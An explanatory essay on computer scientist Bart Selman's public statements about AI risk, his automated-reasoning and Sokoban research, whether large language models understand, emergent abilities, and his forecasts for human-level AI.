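# Bart Selman's views on large language models, surprising capabilities and AI timelines

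## Bart Selman's work and the record of his public statements

Bart Selman is a professor of computer science at Cornell University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main international society of AI researchers. He has spoken publicly about the risks of AI since 2008, when most warnings still came from outside his field. Most of his own research concerned a kind of AI that has little in common with large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write and program. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on an LLM, in November 2022, Selman has commented on these systems only occasionally. He has also signed two open statements about AI and sat on a panel that published a report. Distinguishing his own opinions from those of his co-signers and fellow panelists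 takes some care.

Before Cornell, Selman worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Lucas Perry, who interviewed him at length for the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), introduced him as the author of over 90 publications and a co-founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre that works on making AI systems reliably beneficial to people. He was AAAI's president at the time. A conference biography from shortly before, Underline's *Bart Selman*, lists deep learning and reinforcement learning among his interests, along with planning and knowledge representation, so he was not purely an outside observer of the newer methods.

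### The kind of AI he worked on

Selman made his name in automated reasoning, in which a person writes down a set of statements and a computer works out what follows from them or finds a situation in which they all hold. Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the neighbouring field of constraint programming, used Sudoku to explain the idea to Scallan in *Thinking big* (2026). The puzzle has variables (the empty squares), values that can go into them, and constraints on which values can appear together. Selman did much of his best-known work on satisfiability, a similar problem with a simpler form. Each variable is either true or false, and each constraint is a short list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold.

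Suppose an office has to decide which of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, will work on Saturday. Write A for "Ann comes", B for "Bob comes" and C for "Carol comes", with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The office has four rules:

- Ann or Bob must come: A ∨ B
- Ann comes only if Carol does: ¬A ∨ C
- Bob and Carol cannot both come: ¬B ∨ ¬C
- Ann and Carol cannot both come: ¬A ∨ ¬C

With three people, there are eight possible rosters, few enough to check by hand. With a hundred, there are 2^100, or more than 10^30, which is too many for any computer to check one at a time.

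Random local search starts from a guess and repairs it. Suppose the program guesses that only Ann works on Saturday. This breaks the rule that Ann comes only with Carol, so the program checks which rules would break if it dropped Ann or added Carol. Dropping Ann would break the rule that the office needs Ann or Bob, and adding Carol would break the rule that Ann and Carol can't both come. Each change breaks one new rule, so the program picks at random. If it drops Ann, it then has to bring her back or add Bob. Bringing her back would recreate the old problem, while adding Bob breaks nothing, so the program adds Bob and finishes after two changes. Had it added Carol first, it would have needed at least four.

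If the program always makes the least disruptive repair, it can circle endlessly among rosters that are nearly right. It can escape by sometimes making a random change, even a harmful one, or by starting again from a new guess. Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell published an early procedure of this type, GSAT, in 1992, and reported that it solved hard random problems about ten times larger than systematic methods could. WalkSAT, which Selman developed soon afterwards with Henry Kautz and Bram Cohen, works much as in the Saturday example. Neither procedure can show that a problem has no solution, so if the office's rules contradicted one another, the program would keep changing the roster until somebody stopped it.

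The same methods also apply to planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Kautz and Selman showed in the early 1990s how to turn planning into a satisfiability problem. One variable might stand for "the robot lifts the box at step 3" and another for "the box is on the table at step 3", with a rule that forbids the lifting unless the box is there. Any assignment that satisfies all the rules describes a plan, step by step. Selman kept returning to planning, later with neural networks, in work on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

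In this tradition, people write the machine's knowledge down, so the programmer knows what it contains and anyone can check an answer against the rules. Selman valued that. He told the Future of Life Institute that programs that can generate a billion-step proof in an hour were exciting because they reach mathematical truths beyond the human brain, and he added that "we know how it works", since people designed the program. He also described older research in his field on systems that reason about their own knowledge, including what they do and do not know and what other agents know about them.

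Deep learning gives up much of this. It means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and it lies behind most AI progress since about 2012. A neural network is a set of simple units connected by adjustable numbers. Training changes the numbers gradually until the outputs improve, and nobody writes the rules. Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, opened her introduction to an interview with Selman with the argument that machine learning grew out of pattern recognition and so falls short of true intelligence. Selman was trained on logic but has not simply accepted that argument, partly because he had already seen researchers in his field misjudge its pace.

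### The 2008–09 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of long-term AI futures and chaired it with Selman. AAAI lists 25 panel members, counting the two chairs. They include Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. The panel was to consider whether machines might reach or pass human ability, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of them. After some months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

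The chairs liked the parallel with the biologists' meeting but warned against overstating it. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, in a fast-moving field. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

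In its interim report, which makes odd reading now, the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Still, members wanted more research on verifying the range of things a complex system might do, and some asked for a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The panel handled nearer-term issues well, discussing malware that learns and reasons about its victims, liability for the decisions of autonomous systems, and machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing.

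In July the two chairs moderated a public session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2009), where six members presented highlights of the discussions. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that the study was the origin of that project, an ongoing effort to track AI's effects on society.

Selman's name is on the interim report, but he and Horvitz were summarising a group as its chairs, so the report is a poor guide to his own views. His later recollections are more useful. In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman described a general sentiment that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Members felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. He gave a similar account to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, saying the consensus had been that it was almost too early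 to worry about value alignment and the risks of AI. Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue its objective in ways that respect human values. Selman said that a system trained for one objective will get good at it, and may violate basic human values in the process.

He included himself in that consensus. AI was still a very academic subject, he said, and asking what would happen once it started to work "was premature at the time". He was speaking from memory twelve years later, and his account is not exact in every detail. He recalled 30 or 40 researchers, while AAAI gives 25. But his account is somewhat more credible because he could easily have claimed foresight and didn't.

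He has given two overlapping explanations of what changed. On the slides he dated the shift to about five years after the panel and attributed it mainly to machine perception, because computers were finally beginning to see. In 2021 he gave part of the credit to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, and he praised the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and on whose podcast he was speaking. Some of that may be courtesy. But in both accounts the systems had started to work, and in 2021 he added that companies were now investing heavily and that questions that had been academic had become real.

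The profession took up safety research slowly and unevenly. In February 2017 Selman told Conn, in *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), that the highlight of a recent conference on beneficial AI had been the progress since an earlier meeting in Puerto Rico, with serious technical research on safety now under way. Four years later, as AAAI's president, he said that he had personally seen no papers on existential risk at its conference, which drew about 10,000 submissions, but that he would encourage such papers.

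### The record since ChatGPT

The 2021 interview is the best baseline for judging whether LLMs changed Selman's mind. It took place eighteen months before ChatGPT was released and covers most of the questions people now ask about AI, with answers in his own words. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or "human-level AI"), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, was 20 to 25 years away. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published this interview and the ones from 2017 and 2018. Much of the conversation is about catastrophe because the institute's interviewers ask about it. Selman said in 2021 that the risks of AI had received disproportionate attention compared with its benefits, and he closed by worrying that fear might stop people from developing the good uses.

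The record of Selman's public statements since the release of ChatGPT is small, and press interviews are not a significant part of it. The main items are two signatures from the spring of 2023, a podcast from that autumn, a few slides from 2024 and a panel report from 2025.

In March 2023 Selman signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter (the "pause letter"), which asked for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These were deliberate public acts, and Selman, who has run a professional society, knew that his name carried weight. But a signature is crude evidence of someone's views, because a signer accepts the whole text and may care a great deal about one paragraph and very little about the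 next. The shorter statement leaves less room for that, but it gives no probability, date or account of how the disaster would happen. The signatures don't show which risks Selman thought most likely, or whether he expected a pause to take place.

Selman explained far more of his thinking in a two-part interview with the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*, dated 30 October and 6 November 2023, which is the most direct discussion of LLMs in the record. AI and You's notes to the first part list common sense, AGI, the effect of LLMs on programming, how much these models might really understand, and Selman's experiments in getting ChatGPT to understand geometry. The notes to the second part, AI and You's *177* (2023), list the ability of LLMs to combine knowledge from many fields, AI systems as co-authors of research papers, and where he would place current systems on a scale of general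 intelligence. The notes are good evidence of what occupied him a year after ChatGPT, but not of his answers. For example, the phrase "how much they might really be understanding" doesn't show whether he thought the models understood a lot or nothing. His comments were about the models available in autumn 2023.

In May 2024 Selman presented *The State of AI*, five slides in his own words, to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American academic research. Much of the space goes to a case for public investment. He noted that companies had the best models, and that universities needed shared access to resources of that quality to use AI in science and make it robust, fair and safe. He suggested the names "ScienceGPT" and "EngineeringGPT" for national versions. He had been making a similar case for years. In 2019 he and Yolanda Gil, his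 predecessor as AAAI's president, led a research roadmap that drew on more than 100 researchers, and in 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that AAAI wanted a national AI infrastructure so that research would not end up in a few big private companies.

The slides are strong evidence about his research policy and about how fast he thought the field was moving. They contain almost nothing about danger, but that doesn't show he had retreated from what he had signed a year earlier. With only five slides and a funding body in the audience, he had other things to cover.

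The most recent item is the report of AAAI's panel on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Selman was one of the panel's 24 members, and the panel also surveyed 475 people about its topics. The report is the weakest guide to his opinion, because members of such panels can sign off on a report while disagreeing with parts of it. He knew from 2009 how much disagreement a summary can leave out. The survey is even less informative about his views, since he might not have shared the doubts of most respondents about a given claim.

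## What large language models can do and whether they understand

In May 2021 Selman told the Future of Life Institute that he had learned "never to say that deep learning can't do something", because every time he was surprised a few years later. But in the same conversation he said that translation programs could turn English into reasonable French or Chinese without any idea what the text was about. He expected other researchers to object that the network must understand something deep down, but he guessed that it "understands next to nothing about a text".

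The opinions are consistent if a system can perform well without understanding. On Selman's account, a translation network has found an extremely complicated rule for turning strings of words in one language into strings in another. When research on machine translation began, nobody thought such a rule existed, but it does, and training can find it. The rule works well for reasons that have little to do with how a human translator works.

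Selman was already doubtful in 2018, when he told Creighton that in ten years people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding". Creighton's article illustrated the gap with the example of a person in a soccer outfit cycling down a city street. A human can infer that the cyclist plays soccer, but the AI of 2018 probably couldn't. Current models do this easily, though Selman's forecast was for 2028, which is still two years away.

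### The Sokoban network

Selman's best evidence in 2021 came from Sokoban, a puzzle that involves no language. A warehouse worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a goal square. The worker can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Many other pushes also make the puzzle unsolvable, but less obviously, and the player may not notice until much later.

Selman and two Cornell colleagues wanted to solve hard Sokoban puzzles with reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful attempts. But a random player never completes a plan of two hundred pushes, so the network gets no rewards to learn from. Chess and Go programs avoid this problem by playing against themselves, where one side usually wins even if both play badly. That isn't possible in Sokoban, which has only one player.

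Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got around the problem with a curriculum. They kept the walls of a hard puzzle but left only two boxes and two goals, chosen at random, and trained the network on many of these smaller puzzles. When its success rate stopped improving, they added a box, and they repeated this up to the full set. The network rated each possible push and estimated how many pushes remained. Before each push, a search program used those numbers to explore possible continuations 1,600 times, and the results became new training data. The method solved four of six puzzles that the leading solvers had failed to solve, including one with 16 boxes, taking 9 to 24 hours on each. The best specialised solver solved one of the six when given a full day.

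In the next study by Feng, Gomes and Selman, *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), the program selected its own practice puzzles. It favoured those whose latest result differed from their past record, because it learns little from puzzles it always solves or always fails. The researchers tested it on 225 puzzles that no leading solver had solved. A method close to their 2020 one solved 30 of them. The automatic curriculum and several other improvements raised that to 146, and adding 3,137 easier practice puzzles, without their solutions, raised it to 179, or 80%. One of the solutions took 210 steps. They estimated that the specialised solver would have needed 682 days to solve that puzzle, and an older general-purpose planner more than 50 billion years.

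In the interview, Selman went further, recalling puzzles that took 1,500 to 2,000 steps to solve, whereas the papers report plans of "over two hundred actions" and of several hundred steps. In the 2021 paper, 2,000 steps is the limit at which the program stopped. Selman may have been counting moves rather than pushes. Those two papers count pushes, but *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2022) counts every move the worker makes, which makes a plan three or four times as long. A plan of 500 pushes would then take between 1,500 and 2,000 moves, which would account for his figure, although elsewhere in the interview he was clearly talking about pushes.

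The way the network failed surprised him most. He said it had never learned the concept of a corner. It avoided a particular corner only if a box had already got stuck there, and would push a box into any unfamiliar corner. Human players stop making this mistake within about a minute. His students refused to believe the network did this until they saw it happen.

None of the three papers reports that experiment, and the 2020 paper seems to contradict it, because Feng and colleagues gave the danger of corners as an example of general knowledge that their training could discover. Both accounts could be true, since each network in that study trained on a single puzzle whose walls never moved. It would have met the same few corners repeatedly, and could have learned to avoid each one without any general idea of a corner.

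The papers contain similar oddities that are better documented. As the 2020 network improved on puzzles with many boxes, it got worse at puzzles with few. The researchers pointed out that a chess player who reaches grandmaster level doesn't start losing to beginners. The 2022 study measured how well a network recognised dead ends, which are positions from which the puzzle can't be solved. The network rated the correct move above every dead end 93% of the time on the puzzles it had trained on, 81% on unfamiliar ones and 68% on a very hard set. Yet a search guided by this network solved 69% of that very hard set, which the specialised solver had failed to solve even with two hours per puzzle.

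There is good evidence that systems with superhuman performance can have patchy knowledge, although Selman's account is the only support for the corner story. He used the story as a warning about value alignment and forecasting. He said researchers might fill such gaps in two years or might need another twenty.

### After ChatGPT

An LLM has a great advantage over the Sokoban network because it trains on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people have explained corners, boxes and most other obvious things many times. This could have changed Selman's mind about understanding, and he clearly looked for signs of it. The geometry experiments with ChatGPT that he discussed on AI and You in 2023 were close to the Sokoban question, since a corner is a geometrical idea. The podcast's notes don't include the results or show whether he still thought "next to nothing" was about right.

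In slides from May 2024, Selman wrote that LLMs provide a "telescope for the human mind", but he didn't explain the phrase. He could have meant an instrument that lets the mind see further, or one for looking into the mind. The first reading fits the rest of the slides better, since they are largely about using AI to speed up science and engineering. It also fits his view in 2021 that AI would complement human thought. If he meant the first, he was praising the usefulness of LLMs and took no position on whether they understand.

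People who argue about whether a machine understands often apply different tests. Selman's practical test was to find a system that performs well, then look for something it doesn't know that anyone with the same skill would. A system can fail that test one year and pass it the next. Cheryl Chen, who teaches philosophy at Harvard, has a more demanding standard that correct answers alone cannot meet. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), she said that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Keyon Vafa, a researcher interviewed for the same article, said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand.

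Chen, Grimm and colleagues wrote in *Machine understanding*, a review in a cognitive science journal, that LLMs appear to have some understanding of language. That seems right by Selman's practical test, since a current model can translate a contract and then explain who owes what to whom and what happens if they don't pay. The phrase "next to nothing" fits such a model poorly, but Selman used it to describe the translation programs of 2021, which couldn't do this.

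### Surprise and the scoring rule

Selman made it a rule not to say "never" after being surprised, and researchers disagree about what causes such surprises. Much of the disagreement concerns emergent abilities, which are abilities that larger models have, that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that researchers did not predict from the smaller ones. Selman made a similar point about neural networks in general in 2021. He recalled that many people had thought artificial neurons were far too simple to reproduce what the brain does, but connecting enough of them turned out to be sufficient.

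Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that a sudden jump can come from the way researchers score the model. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of full credit is p^10. Here is what happens as p rises in equal amounts:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
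|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Anyone who looks only at the right-hand column will think that the ability appeared from almost nowhere. The left-hand column shows steady progress.

Miranda explained the mathematics in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Training reduces cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If c is the cross-entropy, accuracy is roughly e^(−c) for a single token and e^(−Lc) for an answer of L tokens that must all be right. As models get bigger, c falls smoothly, but the exponential makes accuracy rise steeply, especially for long answers. When the researchers gave LLMs partial credit, the sharp jumps disappeared.

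They also deliberately produced a jump in computer vision, where researchers generally don't report emergent abilities. They took networks that reconstruct images and scored each image one or zero, depending on whether enough of it was right, and an "emergent ability" appeared.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Sometimes a score without partial credit is also the appropriate one. A Sokoban plan with nine good pushes and a tenth that traps a box in a corner is worthless. Miranda himself advised researchers to know which measure matters for their application.

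Selman's surprise is still fairly reasonable given this. Even if accuracy on each step was rising smoothly, people could have predicted the jump only if they knew which steps the task involved, how accurate each had to be, and whether progress would continue, and few did. The rule against saying "never" also holds without sudden jumps, because slow progress on every step is enough to make a score of zero today a bad guide to the score in three years. Selman himself described the trend in smooth terms in 2024, when he wrote that larger networks with more high-quality data perform better.

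### Plausible reasoning and guarantees

The same arithmetic also limits the models. At 98% accuracy per step, a model has about a 60% chance of completing 25 steps without a mistake, and a 13% chance of completing 100. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a version of Sokoban that a small child could manage. The puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the worker at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The worker walks in one direction throughout, so the model only has to work out how many steps to take.

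They tested three reasoning models from 2025 on corridors between 5 and 100 squares long. Performance dropped when solutions needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors. They seemed to struggle mainly with counting. Some answers also left the worker standing on the goal square, as if there were no box in the way, and on long corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached their length limit. These failures closely resemble Selman's story about corners, except that these models had been trained on many explanations of how boxes and walls work.

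Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher and another former president of AAAI, is the best-known defender of the view that results like these reveal a basic limit. He and his colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that LLMs can't plan but can help with planning when combined with other programs that can verify the result. According to the reasoning chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, which is close to this position, an LLM's reasoning may be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be correct. Selman was on the report's panel but didn't chair that chapter.

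An outside program doesn't always help much. Monti and colleagues had one model, GPT-5-mini, write a formal description of each corridor and pass it to a conventional planner, which can't break the rules. The improvement was modest because the model often got the corridor's length wrong, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. They also cite an earlier study of harder Sokoban puzzles, in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% alone and about 43% with an outside planner.

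The corridor test is narrow, and its designers treat it mainly as a sanity check. Models have to count long rows of identical characters, which LLMs are known to do badly, and the models tested were a year or more behind those of late 2026. The results show that LLMs still had strange gaps in their abilities for some time after ChatGPT, but not that they can't reason. Mathematics is much better evidence on whether they can.

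In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 and told the cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans was reading the body language of people who knew the answers. The story is a fair warning about tests whose answers are already known, including many used on AI, but nobody knew the answers to the problems AI solved in 2026.

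In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

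Selman told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that AI systems working on open conjectures "clearly do a very different kind of mathematics than humans do". He was thinking of the billion-step proofs from his own research tradition, which he offered as an example of how superintelligence might complement people. He was right that AI would settle open conjectures, but these two results don't much resemble those proofs, since people can follow them and neither is a billion steps long. That is less surprising for systems that learned their mathematics from human writing.

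In their 2022 Sokoban paper, Feng, Selman and colleagues observed that even a very long proof usually depends on a few critical choices, with routine work in between. They found the same pattern in their program. At most positions the network's ratings led straight to a good move, but at a few the program had to search through a huge number of possibilities. Good instincts with occasional heavy search is a better description of how people do mathematics than a billion small steps, and it also fits the 2026 results better.

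Kambhampati's point about guarantees still stands, but it no longer implies that LLMs reason badly. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A model can make many mistakes on the way to a proof if Lean catches them. Selman's Sokoban program had a similar safeguard. It allowed only legal pushes, so any plan that reached the goal was correct. Translation, his example of a skill without understanding, has no such safeguard, so someone who reads only one of the two languages has to trust the result.

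## How soon human-level AI might arrive

Selman has put a date on human-level AI, or something close to it, three times, all before ChatGPT. Kumar's *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (2016) contains the earliest, in the summary of a $24,950 research grant. According to the summary, AI researchers generally agreed that progress was accelerating, and "it is believed that human-level AI will be reached" within one or two decades (2026 to 2036). This describes what the field believed, so it isn't clear whether Selman agreed. The project's technical abstract adds "on a range of cognitive tasks", which makes the claim much weaker, since a machine could match people on those tasks and still fail at many others.

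Surveys suggest that machine learning researchers in general didn't share the grant summary's optimism either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2058, while a new group surveyed in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2060. Among those who answered both surveys, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The summary's optimism may have come from Selman's own circle, or just from the way people write grant applications.

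In July 2018, Selman told Creighton that in twenty or thirty years, between 2038 and 2048, machines would probably have "built up the same knowledge that a young adult has". He probably meant the background knowledge that people use to make sense of ordinary situations, since he and Creighton were discussing that. If he meant knowledge of facts, LLMs overtook young adults long ago.

In May 2021 Selman told the Future of Life Institute that AGI was "more 20, 25 years away", or between 2041 and 2046. He expected specialised systems to come first, such as self-driving cars and robots that help people at home. These would gradually merge into systems that could do a few tasks, and eventually a thousand, at which point they would be general.

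| Date | Statement | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Human-level AI in one or two decades (as the field's belief) | 2026–2036 |
| July 2018 | A young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty years | 2038–2048 |
| May 2021 | AGI in 20 to 25 years | 2041–2046 |

The two estimates Selman gave as his own, one for AI with a young adult's knowledge and one for AGI, both centre on about 2043. These milestones aren't quite the same, but he doesn't seem to have shortened his timeline between 2018 and 2021.

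The five-year window in the last row ("20, 25") is probably more precise than he intended. In the same interview he said that nobody could be certain, and that the gaps in what AI systems know might close in two years or take another twenty, which implies a much wider range. He also thought that the exact date might "not matter that much", because problems of safety and value alignment were already appearing and researchers would have to deal with them before AGI arrived.

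### Since ChatGPT

Selman has given no new date in his public statements since ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 he discussed a related question on the podcast AI and You. The episode's notes mention "where Bart places us on a scale" of general intelligence but don't give his answer. Someone who thinks of AGI as a matter of degree has less reason to name the year it will arrive.

The same idea came up in 2025, when Selman sat on a panel with Yolanda Gil and two other researchers at a computing symposium. Griffin (2025) reports in *AI's Path Forward* that the panelists thought AGI could be seen as "an evolving spectrum of capabilities" rather than something that either happens or doesn't. They wanted the field to concentrate on technology that assists people. Griffin attributes these views to the panel as a whole, so Selman might have put them differently.

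Griffin credited Selman with the observation that the subfields of AI are undergoing a "reintegration". Language, vision, learning, reasoning and planning had drifted apart and were now converging, often with the help of LLMs. This closely resembles Selman's 2021 prediction that specialised systems would merge, but he had expected generality to come last, after people had joined many narrow systems together. An LLM is instead broad from the start, because one network can translate, program and answer questions about law, and developers then add other abilities to it.

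Selman's slides of May 2024 are the best evidence that he thought progress had sped up. He wrote that "we're seeing an incredible acceleration of progress" and that the world was at the cusp of a transformation driven by AI. Next to the first claim, he noted that paper submissions to major AI conferences had risen from around 1,000 to over 10,000 in a decade. That is growth of about 26% a year, but it measures how many people are working on AI, not how good the systems are. Acceleration was already a theme in the grant summary of 2016.

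After ChatGPT, Selman expressed a stronger sense that AI was advancing quickly, but he didn't publicly revise his predicted date for human-level AI. He may well have revised it in private. The two statements he signed in 2023 aren't good evidence of a new date, because people with very different timelines signed them.

### Why he expects it

In 2021 Perry asked Selman whether AGI and superintelligence were inevitable if humanity didn't go extinct first. "I do believe so", he said. His only hesitation was that we might be unable to model some aspect of cognition, which he thought unlikely.

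He based this mainly on the surprising success of simple artificial neurons. He reasoned that if such crude imitations worked once enough of them were connected, the simplifications weren't an obstacle, and these networks would eventually match the brain's abilities.

This is a good answer to the people who thought neurons were the problem, but a weaker argument that nothing else is. A network of simple units might also need a body, a better kind of memory or a way of learning that nobody has yet invented. According to the chapter on robotics and "embodied" AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, in AAAI (2025), an agent in the real world needs common sense, which "can only come from interaction" and not from reading text or watching video. But the same chapter reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents with human-level performance or beyond, so this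 objection is about how to reach human-level AI rather than whether it is possible.

Selman's argument also includes no dates. It supports the view that AGI will come, but is equally consistent with 2030 and 2100. His prediction about merging systems is a little more useful for judging progress, since one could count the tasks a single system can do and track whether the number rises. But a system with a thousand skills could still be unable to learn a new one, and learning unfamiliar tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

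### Superintelligence at dinner

Selman could easily imagine superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in mathematics, in scientific discovery, or in weighing ten or twenty conflicting criteria at once, but he doubted that any machine would be better than people at everything.

Selman wasn't convinced that anything could be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above dogs. Most people have met somebody far cleverer than they are, he said, and such people are impressive on certain subjects, but over a meal they are "just like regular people". At dinner with a dog, the human would dominate the whole conversation. He thought human intelligence was already quite general, so people could follow much of what a superintelligence had to say. He gave income inequality as an example of a problem that might be as hard for a superintelligence as for people, and he thought a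 superintelligent politician probably wouldn't win every debate.

Perry replied that a superintelligence might be able to run 10,000 simulated human minds inside its own, in which case human intelligence would be a small part of what it had. Selman conceded that AI could be superhuman at chess and mathematics but still doubted that it could be in daily life and government. Perry pointed out that Selman's examples of superhuman ability all had a clear objective, while the cases he doubted depended on what the objective should be.

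If people disagree about inequality because they value different things, a more intelligent participant can't settle the matter by calculation. But much of the disagreement is about facts, such as what a given tax would do to wages, and a superintelligence could be far better than people at working those out. It might also be far better at persuading people. Later in the same conversation, Selman hoped that a very intelligent system could model everybody's mind, sort out some moral questions and then convince everybody of the results.

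His research may help explain why he expected superhuman ability to be patchy. The 2016 grant was for a study of how quickly AI could go from human to superhuman level, using complexity theory, which deals with how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Speed alone hardly helps with a problem like the Saturday roster, where each extra employee doubles the number of possibilities. A computer a thousand times faster could check every roster for only about ten more people in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

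Better methods can still help enormously. Selman told Creighton that in about 25 years, the best reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions. Complexity theory therefore doesn't set a low limit on superintelligence, but it does give a reason to expect faster progress in some kinds of thinking than in others. The grant proposal included a study of "different categories of cognition" for this reason.

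Perry also asked twice how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI. Selman questioned what superintelligence meant and didn't give a figure. That is reasonable given his view. If machines pass people in one field after another, some will be superhuman at mathematics years before they can run a household competently, so there is no single interval to estimate.

### The doubts of AI researchers

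AAAI's 2025 report has a chapter on AGI. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Most of the press coverage repeated this figure. The Decoder also reports that the panel found current systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously, and had nothing like a person's memory of particular events.

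It is unclear whether Selman contributed to the chapter. AAAI names three outside contributors: Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft. Panel members Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell recorded a discussion of AGI for AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Selman isn't on either list. Like all the panel members, he discussed the report and could comment on its chapters, so he may have influenced this one, but that isn't enough to attribute its opinions to him.

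Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gave the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may be a share of a smaller group. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. If AGI was also an optional topic, the 76% describes only the respondents who chose it.

The question also combined two others, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates: whether bigger models will keep getting better, and whether the abilities they gain will be enough for general intelligence. A respondent could accept the first, doubt the second, and end up among the 76%. In his 2024 slides, Selman endorsed only the first, in a remark about larger networks and more data. He has not said publicly that scaling alone would be enough, and his 2021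 prediction relied on combining different systems. He could have given the majority's answer without changing his predicted date, because the question was about the method, not the year.

In the section on reasoning, 62% of respondents estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, the kind of AI for which Selman became known. Researchers who had spent their careers on such methods might be expected to give a high estimate. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the estimate look too high, although the proof checkers that verify some of those results are symbolic programs.

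*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. However, 70% opposed stopping research until safety mechanisms were in place. If a private company developed AGI, 82% wanted it to be under public control.

Two of the panel's members took opposite views of AI hype. Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter on perceptions of AI, told Gizmodo that people were too ready to accept hype in public discussion. Henry Kautz, who developed WalkSAT with Selman, said that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perception lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". If Kautz was right, many respondents were basing their answers on AI as it was in 2023.

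### The estimate in late 2026

AI systems have improved greatly since Selman made his estimate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most advanced ones were competent in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge by April 2026, whereas those of the previous decade were narrow. A single system now covers many fields, which Selman had expected only near the end of the process.

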